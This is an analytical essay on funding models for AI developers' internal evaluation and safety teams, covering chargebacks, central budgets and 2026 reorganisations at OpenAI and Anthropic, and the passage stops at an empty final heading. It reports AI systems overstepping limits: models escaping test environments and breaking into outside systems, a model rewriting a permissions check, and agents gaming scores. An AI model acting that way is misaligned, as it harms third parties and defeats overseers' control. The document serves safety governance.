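# Funding models for internal AI evaluation and safety teams, and how they affect responsiveness

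## What these teams do and how a company can pay for them

Companies that develop large AI models employ specialists to find out what a model can do, how it misbehaves and how to limit the damage. Some work inside one product group, while others belong to a central evaluation or safety team that serves the whole company. A central team usually earns no revenue, so it depends on others in the company for people, computers and time, which they can usually withhold. How the team is funded can therefore affect which hazards it examines and how soon. AI developers publish little about their internal budgets, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with staff and comparisons with other kinds of organisation.

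### The work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. A tester might give a model a series of hacking exercises, spend days trying to get it to explain how to grow a pathogen, or have it work unsupervised on a long programming task to see whether it cheats.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, gives a fair picture of when this work happens. Under its chapter on the most advanced models, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run light, often automated tests at set points during development, such as after a given amount of training. They fully assess the model before it goes on the market and monitor it afterwards. The work always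 covers four hazards: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation.

Central teams also build safeguards, such as filters that catch dangerous requests, and then try to break them. Many do longer-term research too, for example on how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Unlike a pre-launch test, this research may not be tied to a product or a date, so it may have no obvious customer.

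### Four resources

A team needs staff, computing power, access to models and data, and time before launch. Money buys staff and computing power, but access and time depend on the colleagues who control the models and the launch schedule.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies and found frequent reports of severe understaffing. Practitioners in many of the studies had to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and in some cases could manage only surface-level evaluations. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and they covered fairness and privacy as much as catastrophic risk, so they are good evidence of how practitioners experience the work but weaker evidence about the few teams that test the most advanced models.

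Besides a login, evaluators may need the model's internal signals, its written-out reasoning, its training data, or a version without safety training, since a refusal to answer a dangerous question gives little information about whether the model could answer it. The Code provides for all of these where appropriate. In practice, evaluators can get far less. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One described product teams that would not provide a test connection matching the real product, so the evaluators had to write scripts that scraped the product from outside.

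For most hazards and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, debugging and running a test and analysing the results. A team that receives the final model a week before launch has lost most of that time.

Computing power is the resource outsiders most easily forget. Evaluators learn what a model can do by running it, and every run costs money. The cost is rising because many of the worrying abilities belong to agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks in many steps. Most evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising these caps changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

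If a model's score stops improving as it is given more computing power, the extra power may be useless for that task, or the test's design may have kept the model from using it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws this distinction and recommends reporting capability as a function of computing power, rather than as a single score at a fixed amount. Only a team that can afford large runs can measure capability at the highest levels of computing power.

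According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass through a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* roughly estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. One reason to pay, according to the talk, is that the same capability soon becomes much cheaper to run, so an expensive test today can preview what many people will be able to do before long.

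Some safety tests are inexpensive. *Risky-Bench* (2026) put seven agents through about 1,000 everyday assistance tasks each and estimated the total cost at $1,500. (Its token counts and list prices imply a total closer to $2,400, which is still small.) But most of the models were low-priced, and the tasks averaged 20 turns. A team with little computing power can do much of this kind of testing, but it cannot give the most capable model a long, expensive attempt at something dangerous. So a team that has money for salaries but not for computing power is not fully funded, and people may mistake a low score on its tests for evidence of safety when it mostly reflects a low budget.

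### Four ways to pay

Suppose an evaluator reading logs notices that a new coding model, when stopped by a permissions check, rewrote the check and carried on. She wants to know whether the model would also switch off the company's monitoring if it got in the way. To find out, she needs two engineers for six weeks, several thousand long runs, and a version of the model without its safety training, and she needs the answer before launch. This is an unrequested risk, meaning that no product team has asked anyone to look into it.

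Under **request funding**, the central team's staff or computing power depends on what product teams ask for and pay for. The accounting method is called a chargeback, in which the central team bills each unit by the hour or by the test for the services it uses. Request funding can also work without invoices. If the finance department sizes the team each year by counting the previous year's requests, the effect is much the same.

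Under this arrangement the evaluator has to find another team to pay for her work. A team that works only on other teams' requests is a service unit. She takes her idea to the group that sells the coding assistant, and its manager decides whether to fund it with money that could go to features. If he agrees, they settle the scope, he gives her access to the model, and she runs the test and sends him the report. He can stop the work by never ordering it, which leaves no record of a refusal, or limit it to the part that concerns his own product. He may do either without intending to hide anything.

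Under a **central budget**, top management or the board sets the team's resources, and product teams can neither grant nor withdraw them. The evaluator proposes her project to the head of her team, who weighs it against other projects and assigns engineers and computing power from the team's allocation. Her report goes to the head of the team and then to whoever is responsible for the risk. The head can reject the project, and top management can cut its funding at the next budget round or reassign the chips sooner. The product manager can't block it by withholding money, but he may be able to stall it by delaying access to the model, unless the budget comes with a right of access.

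**Mixed budget with a reserved share.** Product teams pay for some of the work and the centre pays for the rest, including a reserved share that the central team may spend only on work it chooses. If the team has ten people and the reserved share is 30 per cent, the evaluator's two engineers fit within it, and the head of the team can approve them without asking anyone. The evaluator's several thousand runs may not fit. If they need more computing power than is reserved, she must find a sponsor or ask management to cover the difference, and either can stop the larger version of the test. No product team can withhold payment to cancel work she can finish on the reserve alone. The company therefore has to reserve computing power as well as people's hours, and keep urgent requests from drawing on either.

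**Embedded staff.** The evaluator sits in a product team, and the product team pays her. She probably hears about the new model earlier than anyone in a central team would. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff inside product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming plans and could set their priorities accordingly. She raises the idea at the product team's planning meeting, runs the test on a model she already has access to, and reports to the manager who decides her pay. That manager can stop the work at any point by giving her something else to do. Some companies lend central staff to product teams for a project but keep paying them from the central budget, so that arrangement is still central funding.

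Few arrangements will be this pure, because different people can supply different resources. A company might pay salaries centrally, take computing power from a product group's quota and rely on goodwill for access. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to find products to work with. Product teams controlled whether they had anything to test, regardless of who paid their salaries. Finding out who can stop an evaluation therefore requires checking who controls each of the four resources.

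### Two kinds of responsiveness

Managers want an evaluation team to be responsive, which can mean two things. Responsiveness to requests is how quickly and usefully the team answers product teams' requests. Responsiveness to risk is how quickly it starts work on a new hazard, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

A central team could complete 38 of the 40 requests it receives in a quarter, typically within four days, and delight product managers, yet be late in testing the hazard that matters most. In the second week of that quarter, someone might post the log of the coding model rewriting its permissions check. A few people might reply with concern, but if nobody has requested a test, the team might not run its first one until twelve weeks later, after a customer complains. Alternatively, the team might drop everything to test the behaviour within five days and leave product groups waiting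 a month for routine checks, at which point some of them may launch without one.

A company can observe both kinds, provided it keeps the records:

| Measure | Kind of responsiveness | What to count | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | Requests | Working days from a request to a usable report | Shallow tests are faster |
| Share of requests met | Requests | Completed requests, divided by all requests, including those the team declined | Product teams stop asking when they expect a refusal |
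| Share of work the team started itself | Risk | Staff hours and computing power on self-chosen projects, divided by the total | A pet project counts as much as a serious hazard |
| Time from first sign of a hazard to first test | Risk | Days from the first dated warning to the first test run | Without a log of warnings, the clock starts late |
| Share of findings acted on | Both | Findings that led to a fix, a delay or a written decision to accept the risk, divided by all findings | A team can raise its score by reporting only easy fixes |

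The time to a first test is probably the most informative of these measures and the hardest to collect, because somebody has to write down the first sign before anyone knows whether it matters. Companies already track a similar interval for harm that has happened. Under the Code, a signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the authorities a first report.

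The share of findings acted on also needs careful interpretation because a low share may have little to do with how the company funds the team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over getting anyone to fix them. One interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into the company's standard testing platform, then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. The researchers suggest counting how often a company approves product changes that cross the warning threshold.

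### Money, reporting line and authority

People who call a safety team "independent" often mean only that its funding, its reporting line or its authority is independent. Funding refers to who supplies the four resources. The reporting line determines who manages the team, hears its results first and makes decisions about its leader's career. Authority refers to whether the team can block a release, usually through a release gate, a check that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or launches it.

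A team's funding, reporting line and authority can be combined in any way. A team with a generous central budget may report to the head of product. A team that bills product groups for every hour may run a review that those groups can't decline. A well-placed team may only advise. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

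The Code also separates the roles. A risk owner is the person or unit that answers for a given harm if it occurs, and the Code gives this role to executives who also run research or products. It assigns support and monitoring to an executive who runs neither. Others oversee the process or provide assurance that it works. A separate measure requires management to oversee resources for all of these people, but does not specify which budget should fund them.

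Some of the ethics reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues studied were optional at first, with staff chasing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders backed them. Even a formal process may leave evaluators without a say. A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before the shipping date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

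## How AI developers organise and resource the teams now

AI developers publish more about who runs their safety teams than about what those teams cost. The most public information is about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, prompting questions from reporters and lawmakers. Public information about Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI consists mostly of safety frameworks and technical papers. All of this evidence is directly about AI companies, but much of it is self-reported. Outsiders have to infer each company's funding model from who can reassign staff and what triggers the teams' work.

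### OpenAI

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had a central group called Safety Systems, which oversaw the testing of its most advanced models before release. Within it, a team called Preparedness assessed whether models could contribute to a catastrophe and designed safeguards. Public information about the cost is rare, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, a post that CIOL (2025) placed inside Safety Systems. One salary doesn't show how many people or chips the new head would control. Two years earlier, a former employee had estimated to Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people were still working at OpenAI on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

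In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which drew on a Wired report. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

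Mark Chen wrote in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. If the change works as he describes, the safety teams will have better access to models and more time before launch. The published extracts from the memo don't mention more staff or computing power, although more frequent releases give the teams more models to test. Glaese can settle disputes between research and safety over people or chips herself, which is quicker but makes her superiors less likely to hear about them.

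The Financial Times then reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI described it as streamlining ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks.

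OpenAI denied the central claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin added the denial to the top of The Next Web's article and acknowledged that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

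In both accounts, OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior people, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. A team would have its own staff, its own allocation of computing power and someone who could choose between a cyber test and a biology test, whereas leads inside other teams would have only what those teams gave them. According to OpenAI's statement, Jain oversees all the leads, which partly answers the worry that nobody sees the whole picture, but the statement doesn't name a head of Preparedness or mention a budget.

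Accounts also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* mentioned staff cuts, whereas Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since joining from Anthropic in February, was staying to work on AI systems that improve themselves. This fits either account, since self-improvement is one of the three subjects OpenAI listed under Jain.

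The reorganisation coincided with considerable turnover. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of AI safety teams among the recent departures. It also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. Even with the same budget, a team that loses its leaders and changes its reporting line in the same summer will probably be slower to start work on a new hazard.

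Much of OpenAI's safety testing reaches the central team because a launch is approaching. The company has since added monitoring tools that alert the safety and security teams without a request from a product team. According to Fortune (2026), the tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Unanswered alerts stop the model's work, so a shortage of safety staff now affects research managers too, which gives them a reason to want enough people on call.

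### Anthropic

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap publishes dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, which give outsiders an unusual view of how the company moves resources. Many of the goals require people in different departments to work together, and the company hopes that publishing them will force this coordination. All full-time employees and the board receive an unredacted version of the roadmap.

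In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the same resources to speed up a broad programme of ordinary security improvements. Companies normally keep such trade-offs private. By October it had built prototypes of highly secure working environments but had given less attention to matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". This looks like central funding, because management set the goals and moved resources between them. Exploratory work can lose resources under central funding even when no product team is competing for them, since other safety work may be more urgent.

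Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company made a much larger transfer that spring, redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

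The effort began in early April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed in July, so it was not a reaction to them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer alongside the company's responses to those incidents. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that the old monitoring was not designed for. The transfer is therefore an example of a central team acting on a forecast. Much of the burden fell on product teams, which gave up engineers and delayed features for work they had not ordered.

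Anthropic also stopped changing its production training environments for about a month in April. These are the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, and a badly designed one can teach it to cheat. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each flag, and new environments arrived faster than they could vet them. During the freeze, central teams rebuilt the system, while the owners of individual environments did much of the repair work by testing and fixing their own. The review flagged more than 10 per cent of the production mix, and a central team decided whether the repaired environments could return.

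Despite all this effort, developers missed the hazard that surfaced in July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

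One of Anthropic's own models was breaking into outside systems during the same spring in which the company moved 150 engineers to security and related work. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated checks only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It later acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. According to the letter, nothing suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to prove, but the timing supports it. A bigger security budget would not necessarily have helped, because the people directing the effort had overlooked evaluations run by third parties.

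After the discovery, Anthropic made a second round of changes in response to the incidents. It paused external cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier, a model that checks an agent's actions and blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. It then added pre-release tests, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules when it can't succeed legitimately.

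Other work is done on a schedule. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and that the August edition was 186 pages long. Writing a report that long takes staff time whether or not any product team wants its findings.

### Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) traces Microsoft's AI red team to 2018 and links its growing workload to the many new Microsoft products that require red-teaming. The word "require" suggests that much of the team's work comes from company rules rather than individual requests from product groups. The volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates part of the work. The paper is mainly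 about methods and doesn't explain whether product groups pay for this testing.

According to Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025), the people developing a model test it during training to guide their own work, and a group outside the model team runs further tests at major milestones. This group keeps its test material from the developers and gives them only general findings. Because the milestones trigger these tests, developers can't avoid them by not asking for them. The source of the group's computing power is unclear.

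Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, both from 2025, set out hazards and thresholds but don't give headcounts or computing budgets for the people who do the testing. They are evidence of what the companies intended to test, but offer little help in judging whether a central team at either company could start its own project. All four documents date from 2025, so they are also weaker evidence about current structures than the 2026 record for OpenAI and Anthropic.

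### Does automation move the cost from staff to computing power?

If AI agents can do safety research, a central team might need fewer researchers and more chips. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training a small model on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. For each fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

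The researchers put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, five agents working on a fault for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The agents typically tried about 150 methods per fault. The $4 rate excludes the graphics processors, which would need about 75 hours just to train models with that many methods. For an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a cost of $22 per agent-hour including model training, or about $18,000 for 800 hours. The tasks and models differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that training can add substantially to the cost.

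The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, although the contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents could keep the best of many noisy scores. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one, according to the same summary. The results support using agents to search through many ideas cheaply, but they are weaker evidence that a company could do without its best researchers.

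Larger models are a harder test. In the earlier experiment, the agents' most effective method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. An agent did better in the August experiment, where it spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Training a production-size model more than 50 times must require far more computing power than training the small models in the main experiment, most of which had between two and four billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment longer and more expensive.

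Red-teaming is a second example. Anthropic compared an automated system with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, on the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, according to the roadmap. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. However, the test covered only eight questions, and Anthropic was evaluating its own tool.

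For well-defined faults, the main cost probably moves from staff to computing power. The shift is less plausible for new hazards, because somebody has to notice them and design a test before an agent can improve a model's score on it. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. People also have to check the agents, which cheated in 2.4 per cent of the attempts in the August study, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

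Automation makes it more important for a central team to control its own computing power. If the team has to borrow chips from a product group, automation could let its researchers design many more experiments, but the product group would still decide how many they could run. No developer has published both a safety team's spending on salaries and its spending on computing power, so outsiders cannot tell how far budgets have already shifted towards computing power.

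### What developers do not disclose

None of the six developers discloses whether its product teams pay for evaluations through internal billing, or how much of the work is requested by product teams and how much is chosen by the central team. These two facts would most directly identify a company's funding model.

The missing figures are difficult to work around because the companies also don't regularly report how many people belong to each central team or what share of computing power it controls. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to one safety team in 2023, but never published an account of how much it provided. The companies also don't report how many requests their central teams decline, or how often a team abandons its own project because a launch needs its staff.

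The documents mostly describe work triggered by launches, timetables, alarms and management decisions, and hardly mention direct orders from product teams. Request funding could still be common but leave almost no public trace, because a company has good reason to publish its release rules and little reason to publish a product manager's request for a routine test.

Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 that will cover how to fund independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. The proposal is meant to advise governments on outside evaluators, so it may still not disclose the company's internal budget.

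## The case for letting product teams pay for what they request

People outside AI companies have argued publicly for request funding for more than fifty years. The best-known example is British government research. Corporate computing departments have billed colleagues for their services, and Google's reliability engineers depend on product groups for their positions. None of the people involved was discussing AI safety teams or how to fund safety evaluations, so applying their reasoning to a central evaluation team is an argument by analogy.

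### Why charge for evaluations

Product teams know their launches best. The manager of a coding assistant knows which features will ship, which customers will connect it to their payroll systems, and whether the launch has been delayed. A central team has to learn this from meetings and documents, and may spend a month testing a feature that the product team has already dropped.

When evaluations are free, product teams ask for too many. A manager who pays nothing for an eight-week test has little reason to settle for a four-week one. The central team then has to ration its time, usually by making people wait or by serving whoever has the most influence, and neither method reliably puts the most valuable work first.

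Charging product teams for tests makes managers weigh each test against other uses of their resources. A manager who is simply asked whether a test matters will probably say yes, but he has to think harder if getting it means giving up a month of an engineer's time. From his decision, the central team can learn whether he values the test more than that time, which it couldn't learn from a survey.

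Payment also puts pressure on the central team. Evaluators who receive the same budget whether or not product teams are satisfied can choose the tests they find interesting and deliver the report after launch. If product teams can take their money elsewhere, evaluators have to finish on time and write something a product manager can use.

Finally, managers are more likely to act on a finding they have paid for. They chose the question and expect something for their money, whereas an unsolicited report is one more demand on their engineers. Charging might therefore narrow the gap that Ahlawat and colleagues found between measuring problems and fixing them, because the people who can fix the problem would have asked about it.

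### Ten evaluator-weeks

If a central team has 10 evaluator-weeks available and three product teams want a total of 18, it could cut every request in the same proportion or charge 5 budget units per evaluator-week.

| Product | Weeks wanted | Value per week | Weeks after equal cuts | Value after equal cuts | Weeks bought at a price of 5 | Value at a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 6 | 54 |
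| B | 4 | 7 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 4 | 28 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | | 10 | about 54 | 10 | 82 |

Equal cuts give more than four of the ten weeks to C, which has little use for them. At a price of 5, C drops out, A and B get everything they want, and the total value rises from about 54 to 82.

The head of the central team could get the same result by assigning the weeks herself if she knew what each one was worth. But she would have to ask the product teams, and they have a reason to exaggerate. If C doubles its request to 16 weeks, equal percentage cuts give it 6.2 weeks instead of 4.4, and the total value falls to about 44. If C has to pay for its weeks, exaggerating only increases its bill.

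The price has to be roughly right. Any price above 2 and below 7 produces the same total of 82. At 8, team B drops out too, four weeks go unused, and the total is 54, no better than cutting everyone's request. At 1, all three teams ask for everything and the queue returns.

Prices can also help management decide how big the central team should be. An eleventh week would go to C, which values it at 2, so hiring makes sense only if an extra week costs less than 2.

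The calculation assumes that value to the product team equals value to the company, which is false when the harm would fall outside the team that pays. It also assumes that teams can afford what they value. If B is the team for a new product and has 10 to spend, it can buy only two weeks at a price of 5, however useful the other two would be.

### Rothschild's customers and contractors

The idea that users know their needs best is central to Lord Rothschild's 1971 report for the British government. Rothschild ran the government's think tank and had previously coordinated research at Royal Dutch Shell, where the heads of the business divisions ordered work from the company's own laboratories. Parker (2016), in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*, traces the dispute behind the report to the agriculture ministry's complaint that the Agricultural Research Council,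 which wanted scientists to control their own research, was neglecting farmers' needs.

Rothschild argued that all applied research should have a customer. The customer says what is needed, "the contractor does it (if he can); and the customer pays". He thought even distinguished scientists were less qualified to decide what the country needed than the people responsible for meeting those needs. He therefore proposed moving money from three research councils to government departments, which would use it to order research. Each department would have a chief scientist to help it decide what to order.

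Scientists objected loudly. According to Davies's *Rothschild reversed* (2018), 58 per cent of the more than 400 responses to the government's consultation opposed the proposals and 26 per cent supported them. Some critics defended scientists' freedom to direct their own work. Others said Rothschild hadn't shown that the councils were failing, or attacked the sums he wanted to move. Parker agrees that he gave no reasoning for those sums. Bernard Dixon, writing in The Spectator (1971), suggested trying the scheme in some areas and keeping it well away from others.

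Another objection is that customers may not know which research would help them. Hansard's *Government Research and Development* records a House of Lords debate in February 1972 in which this came up. The Earl of Bessborough, who supported Rothschild, repeated his complaint that molecular biology had received £867,000 in a year when research on ageing received only £14,000. Lord Avebury replied that a later witness had corrected the ageing figure to many times that amount. Lord Shackleton then asked whether molecular biology might itself bear on ageing. A department interested in ageing might never have thought to order molecular biology. Similarly, a product manager worried about leaks of customer data may not think to order a test of whether the model evades monitoring.

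Even Rothschild, the best-known advocate of having customers pay for research, thought that some of it needed another source of money. His principle covered only applied research, and Bessborough told the Lords that three-quarters of the science budget would stay outside the customer departments' direct control. The scheme also included a 10 per cent surcharge to pay for basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake.

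A surcharge of that size would fund little unrequested testing. In the example above, A and B pay 50 for their ten weeks, so a 10 per cent surcharge would raise 5, enough for one more evaluator-week. Testing whether a coding model would switch off its monitoring needed 12 evaluator-weeks, which would take the surcharge from twelve rounds of orders. The surcharge would also raise less whenever product teams ordered less, which is when the central team would most need to look for hazards on its own initiative.

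The government accepted most of Rothschild's scheme in 1972, though it moved less money than he wanted. He had proposed transferring 77 per cent of the Agricultural Research Council's grant, but the government settled on £10 million, or 53 per cent of the council's budget, according to Davies. In July 1974 a minister told the House of Commons that government was now commissioning applied research fully on the customer-contractor principle (Hansard, 1974).

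In medicine, however, paying for research gave the customer little control. The government's auditor observed in 1977 that the Medical Research Council, the contractor, seemed to have more control than the health departments paying it. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1979 that the main health department had largely let the council set the objectives and allocate the money. In 1981 the department gave the money back, £13.9 million at 1980 prices. Officials said medical research was a special case. Davies finds that explanation unconvincing and argues that senior medical administrators had acted together to leave the council in charge.

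A product manager who can't judge an evaluation may end up paying for whatever the central team recommends. Control would then be closer to central, even though product teams were paying for their requests. That might be good for safety, but it would remove the main reason for charging them.

The principle survived much longer elsewhere in government. An official review in 1979 was favourable, and ministers reaffirmed the principle in 1993. Parker, who spent much of his career managing research in the agriculture ministry and its successor, credits Rothschild with making publicly funded scientists more accountable, but is less impressed by how well the customers chose. When the government cut research funding by about 30 per cent in the late 1980s and early 1990s, expecting industry to take over near-market work, companies picked up only a limited amount of it. Parker concluded that the ministry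 hadn't been very good at choosing research for farmers and hadn't noticed that they weren't using it. Some of the work dated from before Rothschild, so the research council hadn't chosen well either.

This is evidence against the claim that people use findings because someone has paid for them. The ministry paid on behalf of farmers, who were the intended users. A product manager is usually closer to the engineers who would fix a fault than the ministry was to farmers, but also buys on behalf of others, including the people who use the product.

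### Charging for computing

Corporate computing departments offer better evidence on whether charging for a service reduces waste. In *The Untapped Potential of IT Chargeback*, Ross, Vitale and Beath (1997) studied ten large US firms that charged their business units for central computing services. They interviewed the people who ran the charging systems and 22 of the people who received the bills.

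Everyone who received a bill tried to reduce it. They moved jobs to off-peak hours, deleted redundant data, printed less and fixed inefficient software. At one firm, people disconnected as many devices as they could once the firm charged for each one. They did this even though they didn't think it would significantly affect how their performance was judged, and computing made up only 2 to 11 per cent of their units' expenses. The result supports the claim that people overuse free services, and suggests that even a modest charge can change their behaviour.

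Some of the savings were illusory. At one firm, ordinary desktop equipment carried an infrastructure charge and laboratory equipment did not, so many people called their desktop computers laboratory equipment. This lowered their bills without saving the firm any money. A product team facing a high price for central evaluations could similarly ask its own engineers to run a weaker version, with the cost hidden in the engineering budget.

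Charges can also mislead people about what a service costs. One firm estimated that as much as 80 per cent of its computing costs were fixed, so it saved little when people used less. Ross and colleagues warned that a department with mostly fixed costs could enter a "death spiral", in which falling use forces it to charge the remaining users more, and they then cut back too.

The same thing could happen to the evaluation team if it has to recover a fixed cost of 50. When product teams request ten weeks in total, it can charge 5 a week. If B's product is cancelled, A's six weeks have to cover the full cost and the price rises to 8.3, which A will still pay because it values a week at 9. But if A then cuts its request to five weeks, the price rises to 10 and A leaves too. The company loses its evaluators even though A still wanted five weeks of work and would have paid more than the original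 price.

The study is weaker evidence on whether a provider works harder when it has to win customers, because all ten firms officially required business units to use the central department, and only three had units that could realistically have gone elsewhere. Most managers thought they were economising while the computing department passed its own costs on to them, and many had no idea whether they were getting good value. One firm outsourced the service soon after the study, and a manager there said it had got tired of paying for something it didn't understand.

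Charging worked best at three firms, where it led the computing department and the business units to negotiate over which services to provide and at what cost. At one of them, the department also had to reduce its costs by 5 per cent a year. Managers at these firms were more confident that they were getting good value. The published version, Ross, Vitale and Beath (1999), puts four of the ten firms in this group. In the working paper, the researchers also advised most companies against running the computing department as a profit centre, partly because business units could then reject services that the company as a whole needed.

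One of those three firms added a markup to its charges to fund research on new technology, much like Rothschild's surcharge. The firm dropped the markup after business units complained, and the computing department then had to negotiate with them over its research. If a central evaluation team funds its own projects from a markup, product managers can see how much they are paying for work they didn't order, which gives them a reason to object.

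There is less evidence that charging makes people more likely to use what they receive. In *Chargeback Systems and User Involvement in Information Systems*, Olson and Ives describe greater user involvement in decisions as one aim of charging. That aim is plausible, and the negotiations at the three firms fit it. However, people who help choose a service may still not act on an unwelcome result.

### Google's reliability engineers

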